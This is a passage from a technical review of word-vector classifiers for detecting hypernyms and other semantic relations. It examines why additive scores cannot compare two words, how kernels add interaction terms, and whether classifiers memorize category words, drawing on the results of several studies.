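A few random pairs will be true by chance, which complicates scoring. Checking every random pair by hand would have taken too much work, so Vylomova and colleagues checked only those that at least one classifier had accepted. They could calculate precision this way because it concerns only accepted pairs, but not recall, because they would miss any true pair that every classifier rejected. They therefore report relative recall, which counts only the known true pairs.

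Relative recall can be higher than actual recall but not lower, because it leaves out true pairs that no classifier accepted. Suppose a classifier accepts 92 of 100 known true pairs, so its relative recall is 0.92. If the random pairs contain two more true pairs that no classifier accepted, its actual recall is 92/102, or 0.90.

| Relation | Example | Precision | Relative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
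| Hypernym | (dog, animal) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Part | (airplane, cockpit) | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Event | (zip, coat) | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Collective noun | (army, ants) | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Plural | (year, years) | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Third-person verb form | (accept, accepts) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Past tense | (know, knew) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Third person to past | (creates, created) | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Prefix "re" | (vote, revote) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

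In many of the errors, the words were of the right type but unrelated to each other. The past-tense classifier accepted (turn, took), and the classifier for third-person forms accepted (have, works). The part classifier accepted noun pairs such as (series, radio). Vylomova and colleagues conclude from the verb errors that the classifiers had learned the grammar of the relation but not that both forms must belong to the same verb.

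The precision of 0.13 for parts seems too low for the test as described. The nine relations have 8,355 pairs, so a third is about 2,785, of which roughly 940 should be part pairs. With an equal number of random pairs, the test would have about 5,570 pairs, and a classifier that accepted all of them would have a precision of 0.17. The test may have contained more random pairs than the description implies. The figure is good evidence that the part classifier accepted many false pairs, but it does not establish the exact rate.

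Precision also depends on how common a relation is in the test. Only about 86 test pairs were true collective-noun pairs, so wrongly accepting about 85 others, less than 2% of the test, was enough to lower precision to 0.43. The part classifier had around 940 true pairs and still had much lower precision, so it must have been far less selective.

Vylomova and colleagues also gradually increased the number of random pairs, up to five times the size of the original test, using a split vocabulary. Precision fell rapidly while recall stayed about the same. Any classifier that accepts a fixed share of random pairs would show this pattern, because adding random pairs adds false acceptances but no true pairs. How fast precision falls depends on that share.

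### Why are random pairs so much easier?

The test set had about 390 hypernym pairs and about seven random pairs for each of them. A relative recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.95 imply that the classifier accepted about 360 pairs correctly and about 20 wrongly. Even if all 20 were random pairs, it accepted fewer than 1% of the random pairs. With seven switched pairs per true pair instead, the formula from match error predicts a precision of 0.13.

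The likely explanation is that random pairs rarely have a category word in the hypernym's slot. Vylomova and colleagues drew words of all kinds by frequency, including verbs like "have" and "started". If one random pair in 100 has a category word in that slot, a classifier that checks only for category words will accept about 1% of the random pairs. In switched pairs the second word is always a category word, so the same classifier will accept nearly all of them. Its score on random pairs reflects how rare category words are in the sample, and it can pass that test without comparing the two words.

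This would also explain why the part classifier did so badly. Parts, such as cockpits and wheels, and the wholes they belong to both have ordinary concrete nouns as names, so many random noun pairs look like part pairs to a classifier that judges each word separately. Past-tense forms are a much smaller group, so a random pair is less likely to have a base form in one slot and a past form in the other.

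Vylomova and colleagues didn't test this explanation for hypernyms. They didn't count how many of their random pairs contained a category word or test their original hypernym classifier on a separate set of switched pairs. Their classifiers used the type of kernel that lowered the slope to 0.618 in Levy and colleagues' tests, so the classifiers may have compared the two words to some extent. Even at that slope, precision would be only 0.19 on a test with seven switched pairs per true pair.

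The best support comes from the BLESS experiment of Shwartz and colleagues, which tested one classifier on both kinds of negatives together. The around 670 random noun pairs in the original test portion had almost no effect on the top of the ranking, while adding 139 switched pairs lowered the score by 42 points. All the words were nouns, so the contrast can't come from verbs or adjectives that are easy to rule out. However, the classifier had been trained on random pairs but not on switched ones, which may account for some of the difference.

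### From one dataset to another

Switched pairs change the mix of pairs in a controlled way, while moving a classifier to a different dataset also changes the vocabulary and sometimes the definition of a true pair. Shwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on many unsupervised scores, hoping to combine the scores' robustness with the benefits of training. It performed well on its original dataset, but its performance "dropped dramatically" on another test set, though they don't give figures. They suspect that the available datasets are all somewhat artificial, which makes it easy for a classifier to adapt to the quirks of one of them.

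Turney and Mohammad do give figures, for three methods. The first is concat with a support vector machine. The second, balAPinc, is an unsupervised score for how far the contexts of x are included in those of y, and training only sets its threshold. The third is their own method, similarity differences, which compares x and y with each of 2,086 common reference words and uses the differences between their similarities as input. For example, "dog" and "animal" are about equally similar to "life", so the difference is small, while "table" and "animal" differ a lot in their similarity to it.

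They tested each method on LEDS in three ways. In the first, they divided the pairs at random into ten parts and trained on nine at a time. In the second, they kept pairs that shared a word together as far as possible, so that test words rarely occurred in training. In the third, they trained on their own dataset and tested on LEDS.

| Accuracy on LEDS (%) | Random division | Shared words kept together | Trained on the Turney set |
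|---|---|---|---|
| balAPinc | 72.2 | 72.2 | 68.7 |
| Concat | 87.6 | 82.1 | 65.1 |
| Similarity differences | 91.3 | 88.1 | 74.5 |

Concat fell from 15 points above the unsupervised score to almost 4 points below it. Of the 22.5 points it lost, 5.5 came from separating the words and 17 from changing the training data, so a test that only separated the words would not have shown most of the drop. Turney and Mohammad report that Baroni and colleagues had seen a similar result with other training data, where concat fell from 88.6% to 69.3% and balAPinc stayed at about 70%.

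Turney and Mohammad regard training on one dataset and testing on another as the most realistic of these tests, because a program in commercial use will process pairs quite unlike its training pairs. They add that more training data of the same type wouldn't close the gap.

Shwartz and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that unsupervised methods are more robust. balAPinc fits that claim, since it lost only 3.5 points. Similarity differences lost almost 17 points but was still the most accurate method on the new data, so the more robust of these two methods was the less accurate. A score with one adjustable threshold gains little from training and has little accuracy to lose when the data change.

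It is unclear how much of concat's drop comes from label priors. Most positive pairs in Turney and Mohammad's dataset, such as (car, engine), aren't hypernym pairs, whereas all the positives in LEDS are. A classifier trained on their dataset would probably do worse on LEDS even if it compared the two words perfectly.

The Kotlerman results are less informative. After training on the Turney set, the three methods scored between 56.1% and 58.2% on a balanced version of the Kotlerman set, with no significant differences. Concat scored 56.1%, slightly more than the 55.4% it got after training on Kotlerman pairs with shared words kept together. Changing the training set did not lower its score because it had learned so little from the Kotlerman pairs.

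## Why can a classifier built on two word vectors miss the relation between them?

The classifiers that accepted pairs like (rifle, animal) had information about both words. Many of them calculate the score in a way that couldn't have compared the words, whatever the training data. Others could have compared them, so their errors need a different explanation.

### One part for each word

Let x and y stand for the vectors of the two words, with 300 numbers each. With concat as input, a linear classifier has 600 weights. The first 300 only ever multiply numbers from x, and the other 300 only multiply numbers from y. Call these two groups of weights u and v. As Roller and Erk point out, the score then splits into separate parts:

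score(x, y) = u · x + v · y + c = a(x) + b(y) + c

Here a(x) = u · x, b(y) = v · y, and c is a constant. "Dog" adds a(dog) to the score whether the second word is "animal" or "vehicle". The formula has no interaction term, that is, no term that depends on both words jointly.

With diff as input, there are only 300 weights, w, and the score splits in the same way:

score(x, y) = w · (y − x) + c = −w · x + w · y + c

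A linear classifier on the difference between the two vectors is concat with the extra condition that u = −v, so whatever "animal" adds to the score as the second word, it subtracts as the first. This helps with direction because the scores of (dog, animal) and (animal, dog) add up to 2c, so if c is zero or negative, the classifier can't accept both. But it still only places every word on a single scale and checks whether y is far enough above x. If "animal" is far enough above "car", it accepts the unrelated pair (car, animal).

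### The same result from kernels

Levy and colleagues reached this conclusion by another route. A support vector machine can calculate its score by comparing the new pair with training pairs:

score(x, y) = Σₛ αₛ · K((x, y), (xₛ, yₛ)) + c

The kernel K measures how similar the new pair is to training pair s. The weight αₛ is positive for true training pairs, negative for false ones, and zero for pairs that don't affect the boundary. For a linear classifier, Levy and colleagues give these kernels:

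concat: K = x · xₛ + y · yₛ

diff: K = x · xₛ + y · yₛ − x · yₛ − y · xₛ

All vectors are scaled to length 1, so each product is a cosine. Suppose the new pair is (wolf, animal) and the training pair is (dog, animal). The term x · xₛ compares "wolf" with "dog", and y · yₛ compares "animal" with itself. The two extra terms in diff compare words across slots: x · yₛ compares "wolf" with the training pair's "animal", and y · xₛ compares the new pair's "animal" with "dog". Since (dog, animal) is a true pair, similarity across slots lowers the score.

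Every term in the score compares a new word with a training word, and none of them is x · y, which would compare the two new words with each other. The pair (sofa, animal) can therefore get a high score if (chair, furniture) and (dog, animal) are both true training pairs. "Sofa" resembles "chair", "animal" matches "animal", and the classifier adds up these similarities even though they come from two different training pairs.

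### A proof with four pairs

Take the true pairs (dog, animal) and (car, vehicle), and the switched pairs (dog, vehicle) and (car, animal). If the score has the form a(x) + b(y) + c, then

score(dog, animal) + score(car, vehicle) = score(dog, vehicle) + score(car, animal)

because both sides equal a(dog) + a(car) + b(animal) + b(vehicle) + 2c. If both true pairs score above zero, the total on the left is positive, so at least one switched pair must also score above zero. Nor can the classifier rank both true pairs above both switched ones, since the left side would then be larger than the right.

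Suppose a(dog) = 1.0, a(car) = 0, b(animal) = 0.2, b(vehicle) = 0.7 and c = −0.5.

| Pair | Correct answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (dog, animal) | yes | 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (car, vehicle) | yes | 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (dog, vehicle) | no | 1.0 + 0.7 − 0.5 | 1.2 |
| (car, animal) | no | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 | −0.3 |

The scores of the true pairs add up to 0.9, and so do the scores of the switched pairs. The classifier correctly rejects (car, animal), but it gives its highest score to (dog, vehicle). Any change that lowers the score of (dog, vehicle) must raise the score of (car, animal) or lower the score of a true pair.

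The proof holds for any word vectors and any amount of training data. The functions a(x) and b(y) don't have to be linear. They could come from two large neural networks, one for each word, as long as the classifier only adds their outputs. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such models additive. They study classifiers for images with text, where the same problem arises, and note that additive models can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules for combining two yes-or-no inputs. The exceptions are "the inputs are the same" and "the inputs are different". The four pairs require one of these two rules, because a pair is true when both words belong to the same category.

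Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020), in *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models*, review methods for predicting which drugs act on which proteins. With an additive score, a drug that scores higher than another against one protein scores higher against all of them, so a single drug would be the best choice for every protein. Likewise, if (dog, animal) scores above (car, animal), then (dog, vehicle) must score above (car, vehicle).

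The proof also explains why the additive classifier of Shwartz and colleagues, logistic regression on concat, barely separated true pairs from the switched pairs they made from BLESS. If switched pairs use every first word and every second word exactly as often as the true pairs do, an additive classifier must give both groups the same average score. Shwartz and colleagues made their switched pairs in roughly this way.

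Additivity explains only part of the high match error, because the classifiers accepted many more switched pairs than the additive form required. If an additive classifier accepts every true pair in a test where no word repeats, it must also accept at least one of every two corresponding switched pairs, such as (dog, vehicle) and (car, animal), so its match error is at least 50%. If it accepts only a share r of the true pairs, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about r²/2, or 32% at a recall of 0.8. The line that Levy and colleagues fitted gives about 75% at that recall. The comparison is rough because their test sets repeat category words, which can lower the minimum further.

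### Do polynomial kernels have the same flaw?

Levy and colleagues also tested support vector machines with quadratic kernels. They write that polynomial kernels lack the term x · y too, "and thus suffer from the same flaw". The observation about the kernel is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Squaring the kernel for concat gives

K = (x · xₛ + y · yₛ)² = (x · xₛ)² + (y · yₛ)² + 2(x · xₛ)(y · yₛ)

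The last term multiplies a number that depends on x by a number that depends on y. To get the classifier's score, we have to add up these terms over all training pairs, each with its weight αₛ:

Σₛ αₛ · 2(x · xₛ)(y · yₛ) = xᵀMy, where M = 2 Σₛ αₛ xₛyₛᵀ

M is a table of numbers with one row for each position in x and one column for each position in y. Written out, xᵀMy is the sum of all products Mᵢⱼ · xᵢ · yⱼ. If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this sum is exactly x · y. The full score is now

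score(x, y) = A(x) + B(y) + xᵀMy + c

The four-pair proof no longer applies, because xᵀMy multiplies entries of x by entries of y and so doesn't split into one part for each word. Levy and colleagues looked for x · y in the comparison with a single training pair, but an interaction can also arise from summing the comparisons with many pairs. Viljanen and colleagues find the same kind of products in the quadratic kernel for drugs and proteins, where a product can represent a certain chemical structure in a drug binding to a certain receptor.

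A quadratic kernel on diff produces an interaction too, because squaring a difference gives a product of the two numbers:

(yᵢ − xᵢ)² = yᵢ² + xᵢ² − 2xᵢyᵢ

A linear classifier can have an interaction term if its input already contains products. Roller and Erk's Asym model, for example, takes as input the differences between the two vectors and the squares of those differences. They list it among the linear models, but its score isn't additive in the two words, because each squared difference includes a product of the two vectors' values.

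Hessel and Lee confirmed experimentally that polynomial kernels can learn an interaction. They generated pairs of random vectors and labelled each pair by whether its dot product was positive or negative. Neither vector alone gives any information about the label. They then made the task harder by transforming the two vectors differently, one into 2,000 numbers and the other into 1,000. A linear classifier labelled 52.8% of the test pairs correctly, which is close to guessing. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel reached 99.6%, and a neural network reached 99.0%. About 4,000 training pairs were enough, although Hessel and Lee had made the task easier by leaving out pairs with a dot product near zero.

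### One classifier, two training sets

A classifier that can represent an interaction between two word vectors may still accept switched pairs, as a small example shows. Suppose "dog" and "animal" both have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), "car" and "vehicle" both have (0, 1, 0, 0), "oak" has (0, 0, 1, 0), and "spoon" has (0, 0, 0, 1). The dot product x · y is then 1 for the true pairs and 0 for the false ones, so the vectors contain enough information to tell them apart.

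The first training set has the two true pairs and (oak, spoon) as the only negative. The second has the two true pairs and the two switched pairs. The table shows the scores that support vector machines on concat would give.

| Training set | Kernel | Each true pair | Each switched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs and (oak, spoon) | linear | 1 | 1 |
| True pairs and (oak, spoon) | quadratic | 1 | 0.67 |
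| True and switched pairs | linear | same score for all four | same score for all four |
| True and switched pairs | quadratic | 1 | −1 |

When trained on the first set, the classifier with the quadratic kernel accepts the switched pairs. It could have used the dot product, which fits all three training pairs, but the training data did not require it to. When trained on the second set, the same kind of classifier rejects the switched pairs. The linear classifier fails on the second set even though it was trained on all four pairs with their labels.

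The switched pairs' score of 0.67 in the second row might look like partial success, since it is lower than the true pairs' score. However, the true pairs get the extra 0.33 only because they were in the training data. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers kernel models in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For word pairs, this means that any two different words in the same slot are equally similar. The score of a training pair then has the form

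f(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y)

The last part, f₁₂, lets the model fit any labels, but it exists only for combinations in the training data. New combinations of known words test whether the model has learned the relation, but without f₁₂ the model gives them only the additive score f₁(x) + f₂(y).

Real word vectors don't meet this condition, because "wolf" is more similar to "dog" than to "car". If "wolf" has the vector (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0), the quadratic classifier trained on true and switched pairs scores (wolf, animal) at 0.68 and (wolf, vehicle) at −0.68, even though "wolf" was not in its training data. The theorem fits the random vectors of Weeds and colleagues better, since any two of them are almost equally dissimilar. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, on average, models with random vectors are additive on new combinations.

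They also trained several kinds of deep neural network on combinations of images. A formula that adds up values for the components and combinations seen in training predicted the networks' answers well. But they chose tasks that such a formula can solve, so the result doesn't show what the networks would do on a task like the four pairs.

### How much data does an interaction need?

Even when the labels depend on both words, a classifier may have too few examples to learn that dependence. With 300 numbers per word, concat has 600 inputs, but multiplying each number from x by each number from y gives 90,000 products. Most of the word-pair datasets have only a few thousand pairs.

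*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) measures how hard it is for neural networks in recommender systems to learn a dot product. The network received two vectors joined end to end and had to predict their dot product from noisy examples. With 128 numbers per vector and about 11.5 million training pairs, its average error was still more than 0.02 above that of the true dot product. In film-rating competitions, a difference of 0.01 counts as very large. Always predicting the average would give an error 0.28 above that of the dot product, so the network had still learned most of the rule. Hessel and Lee needed far fewer pairs because their classifiers only had to predict the sign.

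Viljanen and colleagues predicted one measure of similarity between drugs from another. With up to about 1,000 training pairs, the additive model performed about as well as models that use products, but with more data it performed clearly worse. They suggest that an interaction can easily "drown" when the vectors have many dimensions.

### Able to compare the words but not doing so

Random forests aren't limited to additive rules either. A decision tree can test whether x resembles the names of animals, then apply a different test to y depending on the result. The forest that Santus and colleagues built accepted far fewer switched pairs after they retrained it with such pairs as negatives. It could therefore make the distinction, but little in its original training data required it to.

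Hessel and Lee developed a way to measure whether a trained model uses an interaction. They run it on every combination of the texts and images in a test set, including mismatched ones, and calculate the closest additive approximation to its scores:

f̂(x, y) = (average score for x) + (average score for y) − (overall average)

If the additive approximation performs as well as the original classifier, the interaction isn't improving performance. In the example with four pairs, the successful quadratic classifier gives one of each word's two pairs a score of 1 and the other a score of −1. Each word's average score is therefore zero, so the additive approximation gives all four pairs the same score.

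They applied this to seven tasks with images and text, such as judging the sentiment of tweets. On six of them, removing the interaction made almost no difference. On one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model reached 76.1% accuracy, a polynomial kernel model reached 80.9%, and the additive approximation of the polynomial model reached 80.7%. The polynomial model's advantage therefore came mostly from better rules for text and image separately, and almost none of it came from combining them.

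The result was different on a dataset of questions about images, designed so that neither the question nor the image is enough on its own. Removing the interaction between them lowered the accuracy of the neural network LXMERT from 70.3% to 40.5%. This type of network can therefore combine text and image when the data requires it, and it was also among the models used for the seven other tasks.

A more flexible word-pair classifier can improve without comparing the words. Two kernels that include x · y reduced match error, but Levy and colleagues found it hard to rule out this explanation. They attribute part of the small gain in F1 to the kernels being nonlinear. They also suspect that vectors built separately for each word may not contain enough information about how two words are related.

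### Two causes

A classifier can miss the relation for two reasons. If its score is additive, it can't express the relation. If its score can include an interaction, it may still fail to learn one from the training data, either because a simpler rule fits the labels or because there are too few examples.

Adding switched pairs to the training data helps to tell the two causes apart. An additive classifier will keep making errors even on the training pairs, since the four-pair proof applies to them too. A classifier that can represent an interaction should improve, as the random forest did. The match-error results can't separate the causes, because Levy and colleagues fitted a single line to the linear and quadratic classifiers together.

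## Does the classifier memorize words or learn what category words have in common?

An additive classifier gives each second word a score, b(y), that stays the same whatever the first word is. Researchers agree that b(animal) is high after training on pairs like (dog, animal), but they disagree about why. The classifier may only have linked the word "animal" to true pairs, or it may have learned something about category words in general that also works for new ones.

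Levy and colleagues argued that much of the classifiers' success came from lexical memorization. On BLESS, classifiers could score high using y alone, and scores dropped sharply under a lexical split. They proposed that the errors remaining under the split occur because classifiers learn whether y is a likely category word.

Shwartz and colleagues agree that the classifiers don't capture the relation, but doubt that they only memorize words. When they repeated their own experiments with a lexical split, performance "did not decrease dramatically". They suggest that classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain category words. In their BLESS data, "device" was a training word and "appliance" a test word. The two words are similar, so a classifier that has learned to accept pairs ending in "device" will also tend to accept pairs ending in "appliance".

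The two positions are more similar than they seem, partly because the meaning of "lexical memorization" has shifted. Levy and colleagues define it as learning about a specific word, but Roller and Erk also apply it to learning what a typical category word looks like.

### Three things a classifier could have learned

Suppose the training data include several true pairs ending in "device" but none of the words "toaster", "salmon" or "appliance". The table shows how a classifier would label three new pairs, depending on what it has learned.

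| What it has learned | (phone, device) | (toaster, appliance) | (salmon, appliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of particular words | accepts | can only guess | can only guess |
| What category words have in common | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The relation itself | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Under a lexical split, a classifier can't use the labels it memorized for single words, but it can still detect category words in general. It can score very well this way if few of the false pairs end in a category word, as in BLESS. A good score under a lexical split therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned the relation. The test also needs switched pairs like (salmon, appliance), which the classifiers in Levy and colleagues' match-error test accepted almost as often as true pairs.

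In a linear classifier, remembering words and detecting category words aren't separate abilities. Suppose training on pairs ending in "device" adds twice the vector of "device" to the weights v. If all vectors have length 1, then

b(device) = 2 · cos(device, device) = 2

b(appliance) = 2 · cos(device, appliance)

If the cosine between the two words is 0.7, "appliance" gets a score of 1.4 even though it never appeared in training. If every word has a random vector instead, the cosine is close to zero, and so is the score for "appliance". This fits the experiment by Weeds and colleagues, in which random vectors worked as well as real ones except when the test words were new. Depending on the vectors, the same training procedure can produce a classifier that only memorizes words or one that also recognizes new category words.

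### How much of the drop comes from forgotten words?

Shwartz and colleagues attribute the large drop that Levy and colleagues found to a lack of training data. If a share s of the vocabulary goes to training and words pair up independently, the pairs divide as follows:

training: s², test: (1 − s)², discarded: 2s(1 − s)

With s = 1/2, a quarter of the pairs remain for training and half are discarded, which matches the split by Levy and colleagues. Shwartz and colleagues discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of the rest for training. Their training set therefore had about 63% of all pairs, two and a half times the share with s = 1/2, but their test set had only about 7%.

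Other differences between the experiments could matter. Levy and colleagues used F1 and tested hypernyms against all the negatives in a dataset. Shwartz and colleagues mostly used average precision and tested hypernyms against one other relation at a time. They also give no scores for their lexical split, so readers can't check how small the decrease was. Roller and Erk found that results can vary considerably from one random lexical split to another, so a single split is weak evidence for either side.

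Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, noticed that Levy and colleagues had chosen their settings using validation pairs from the training vocabulary. This favours settings that help a classifier remember words, which may do badly on new words. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan therefore gave the training, validation and test sets separate vocabularies.

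The dataset had 70,679 pairs, and the lexical split kept 28,295 of them. The table shows the F1 scores of four methods. SLQS is an unsupervised score that compares how general the typical contexts of two words are. The "paths" are the grammatical links between x and y in sentences that contain both.

| Method | Random split | Lexical split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLQS | 0.589 | 0.464 | 0.125 |
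| Concat | 0.746 | 0.637 | 0.109 |
| Paths | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.101 |
| Paths and word vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.201 |

SLQS can't memorize words, because it uses the data only to choose a threshold and the number of contexts. Its score still dropped more than concat's between the two splits. The pairs in the lexical test set were probably harder, or had a smaller share of positives, so a drop between the splits isn't enough to measure memorization.

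The path-only method also lost 10 points, which Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute to overgeneralization. It learned specific paths under the random split, such as "X is Y published" for magazines, but only the general "X is Y" under the lexical split, which also matches "chocolate is a big problem".

The last two rows are better evidence that familiar words help. Adding word vectors to the paths raised F1 by 14 points under the random split but by 4 under the lexical split. Both rows use the same test pairs, so harder pairs are a less likely explanation for the difference, but the lexical split also had less than half as much training data.

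Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan also question whether a lexical split is a realistic test, because in practice a program has usually seen one or both words in other pairs, and a word's label prior is then useful. Vulić and colleagues repeat this argument and provide both kinds of split for HyperLex. The argument holds only if the pairs in use have a similar mix to the training pairs, because otherwise the priors are wrong.

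### What the learned weights look like

Roller and Erk examined the classifier's weights instead of comparing scores. They trained logistic regression on concat, using word vectors of 300 numbers. The weights for the second word, v, are also 300 numbers, so v can be compared with the vector of any word in the vocabulary. Roller and Erk reasoned that if the classifier had only memorized its training words, those words should be the closest to v.

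Few of them were. For BLESS, the five closest words were "goods", "lifeform", "item", "equipment" and "herbivore". For LEDS, they were "material", "structure", "object", "process" and "activity". The closest words for the medical pairs included "unlockable" and "team-up", which have no obvious connection to medicine.

However, weights that store many words may not be close to any of them. Suppose a classifier stores 129 category words by adding up their vectors, 129 being the number that Shwartz and colleagues counted in part of BLESS. If the vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the sum and each word is 1/√129, or about 0.09. Roller and Erk had a vocabulary of 250,000 words. Among that many random vectors of 300 numbers, the closest to the sum would have a cosine of about 0.26 with it. None of the nearest words would then come from the training data, even though the classifier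 had only memorized. Real word vectors aren't random, and the lists for BLESS and LEDS contain more general nouns than chance would produce. These lists suggest a detector, but the absence of training words doesn't prove it.

Roller and Erk then compared the weights with contexts. Singular value decomposition splits the table of words and contexts, M, into a vector for every word and a vector for every context. The product of the two approximates the original entry:

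M(y, c) ≈ y · c

If v points in the same direction as the vector of some context c, then b(y) = v · y is high for words strongly associated with c. The contexts closest to v therefore show which kinds of second word raise the classifier's score.

For BLESS, the six closest contexts were all "such as" followed by a noun, namely "submarine", "ship", "seal", "plane", "rack" and "rope". A word gets a high score if it occurs before phrases like these, as "vehicles" does in "vehicles such as submarines". For the medical pairs, all six contexts contained "such as" or "including". Roller and Erk report that similar contexts dominate the next 30 to 50 places on the lists.

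The pattern was weaker on the other two datasets. On LEDS, two of the six contexts contained "such as". Roller and Erk explain that LEDS uses the same words in true and false pairs, so the classifier gets no clear signal from them. On the Turney set, which mixes many relations, only one of the six contexts contained "such as". When they retrained the classifier with only the Turney set's hypernym pairs as positives, "such as" contexts moved to the top.

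Levy and colleagues had found weaker signs of this. They used uncompressed PPMI vectors whose contexts record a neighbouring word and its position. The contexts with the highest weights for y included "such" and "including" directly after the word and "other" directly before it. They also included contexts specific to one dataset, such as "psychosomatic" before the word, which picks out "symptom" in the medical pairs. Roller and Erk think the signal was weaker because uncompressed vectors treat every context separately. A classifier can't apply what it learns about "such as ship" to "such as submarine".

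These contexts don't rule out memorization either. "Vehicle" occurs in phrases like "vehicles such as submarines", so weights that only add up the vectors of known category words will also resemble "such as" contexts. Results on new words are better evidence that the classifier learned what category words have in common. When no word occurred in both the training and test data, Roller and Erk's concat classifier had an F1 of 0.612 on BLESS, compared with 0.17 for accepting every pair.

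### Why traces of a pattern don't link the two words

The phrases that Roller and Erk found are known as Hearst patterns. Hearst (1992) used them in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* to find hypernyms automatically. One of her examples begins "The bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang". A reader who has never heard of either instrument can tell that a Bambara ndang is a kind of bow lute. Other patterns appear in "bruises, wounds, broken bones or other injuries" and "all common-law countries, including Canada and England". A single sentence can be enough to identify a hypernym because it names both words and shows how they are related.

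Word vectors break this link. Take two short texts:

- Text A: "animals such as dogs" and "vehicles such as cars"
- Text B: "animals such as cars" and "vehicles such as dogs"

Suppose a program records the two words on either side of each word, with their positions, as Levy and colleagues did. In both texts, "animals" and "vehicles" have "such" one place after them and "as" two places after. "Dogs" and "cars" have "as" one place before them and "such" two places before. The records are identical, so no classifier could tell from them which text calls dogs animals. In a larger body of text, "dog" and "animal" will also share other contexts, which is indirect evidence that they belong together.

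This is why Levy and colleagues suspect that vectors of single words lack the necessary information. The case is less clear for the vectors Roller and Erk used, because their contexts include the other word in the pair. In the original table, the row for "animal" has an entry for "such as dog", which records that the two words occurred together. But in an additive classifier, that entry adds the same amount to the score for (car, animal) as for (dog, animal). Roller and Erk stress that their contexts aren't true Hearst patterns, since they only indicate that a word often appears in the hypernym's place.

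### Names and their categories

In *Instantiation*, Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018) studied a related problem, in which the first word is a name, as in (Mumbai, city). They took 5,469 true pairs from WordNet, with 4,750 names and 577 categories, and created four kinds of false pairs. They tested each kind separately, with equal numbers of true and false pairs and no shared words between training and test data. The table shows F1 for logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, both using concat. Accepting every pair would give an F1 of 0.67.

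| False pairs | Example | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | (city, Mumbai) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two names | (Mumbai, Vicksburg) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Any wrong category | (Mumbai, statesman) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Wrong category of a similar type | (Mumbai, residential area) | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The first two rows require only telling categories from names, and logistic regression does well on both, even with new words. In the last two rows, every pair is a name followed by a category, so that distinction doesn't help. Accepting 61% of the pairs at random would also score 0.55. This is the clearest evidence that a classifier can pass one test under a lexical split and fail another, depending on which false pairs each test contains.

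The neural network learned something about how the two words fit together. Much of this may be matching broad types, such as places with kinds of places, because its score falls from 0.85 to 0.70 when the wrong category is of a similar type. A score of 0.70 may not be close to guessing, though, because if the network accepted about half the pairs, it would have been right on about 70% of them.

Gupta and colleagues also tested classifiers with words shared between the training and test data. Allowing shared words raised the F1 of a network with two hidden layers from 0.69 to 0.83 on wrong categories of a similar type, but only from 0.96 to 0.98 on reversed pairs. Their split kept 90% of the training data on average after shared words were removed, so a lack of data probably does not explain the 14-point gap, at least for this relation.

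Gupta and colleagues attribute the higher scores to learning which words make good categories, or which names go with particular categories. The second isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a network that has seen many physicists in training can recognize another one by its similarity to them, and it needs both words to do that. A lexical split removes this legitimate information along with the label priors.

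The vectors help to explain why the detector is so easy to learn. When Gupta and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity, many of the category words, mainly professions and social roles, tended to end up together. This supports the idea that category words have their own regions. Names also resembled other names in their category more than the category word itself (average cosine 0.22 versus 0.16). In a test using only the 159 categories with at least five names, replacing the vector of a word like "scientist" with the average vector of known scientists raised the network's F1 on wrong categories of a similar type from 0.71 to 0.79.

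### Stricter splits

If classifiers learn regions, keeping the training and test words separate isn't enough to make the test vocabulary truly new. Pitarch, Bobed and colleagues (2024), in *Building MUSCLE, a Dataset for MUltilingual Semantic Classification of Links between Entities*, describe one form of this problem, semantic memorization, in which a classifier always assigns the same relation to words from one subject area. They used links between concepts to divide their data by subject. Vylomova and colleagues had seen something similar when they grouped word pairs by their difference vectors, without using labels. Collective-noun pairs like (ambush, tigers) fell into a large mixed group with other pairs whose second word referred to a living thing, such as (antibiotics, bacteria).

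*RankAlign* (2025), a study of language models, uses two stricter splits on a hypernymy dataset with only 44 hypernyms. The first reserves ten hypernyms for the test, including "vehicle" and "jewelry", which were checked to have little in common with the training hypernyms. This makes it harder for a detector to succeed through similarity alone. The second split allows no word to appear in both training and test pairs, but avoids discarding half the data. It treats words as points and pairs as lines between them, then looks for a division of the points that cuts few lines. This left 2,676 training pairs and 419 test pairs, compared with 3,000 and 1,000 under the random split.

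Researchers also still use ordinary lexical splits, in which no word appears in both the training and test sets. In *Fine-tuning language models to recognize semantic relations*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2023) found that the language models BERT and T5 came close to human performance on standard datasets but fell well short of it with a lexical split.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of three language models, using different words for training and testing. On Llama 3.1, the largest of the three, the classifiers correctly identified up to 75% of hypernym pairs when choosing between four relations and "unrelated". They also tested reversed pairs but describe no test with switched ones. A classifier could handle reversed pairs just by judging how general each word is, so these results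 don't show whether the trained classifiers would reject a switched pair such as (salmon, appliance).

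## Why does training favour a shortcut over the intended rule?

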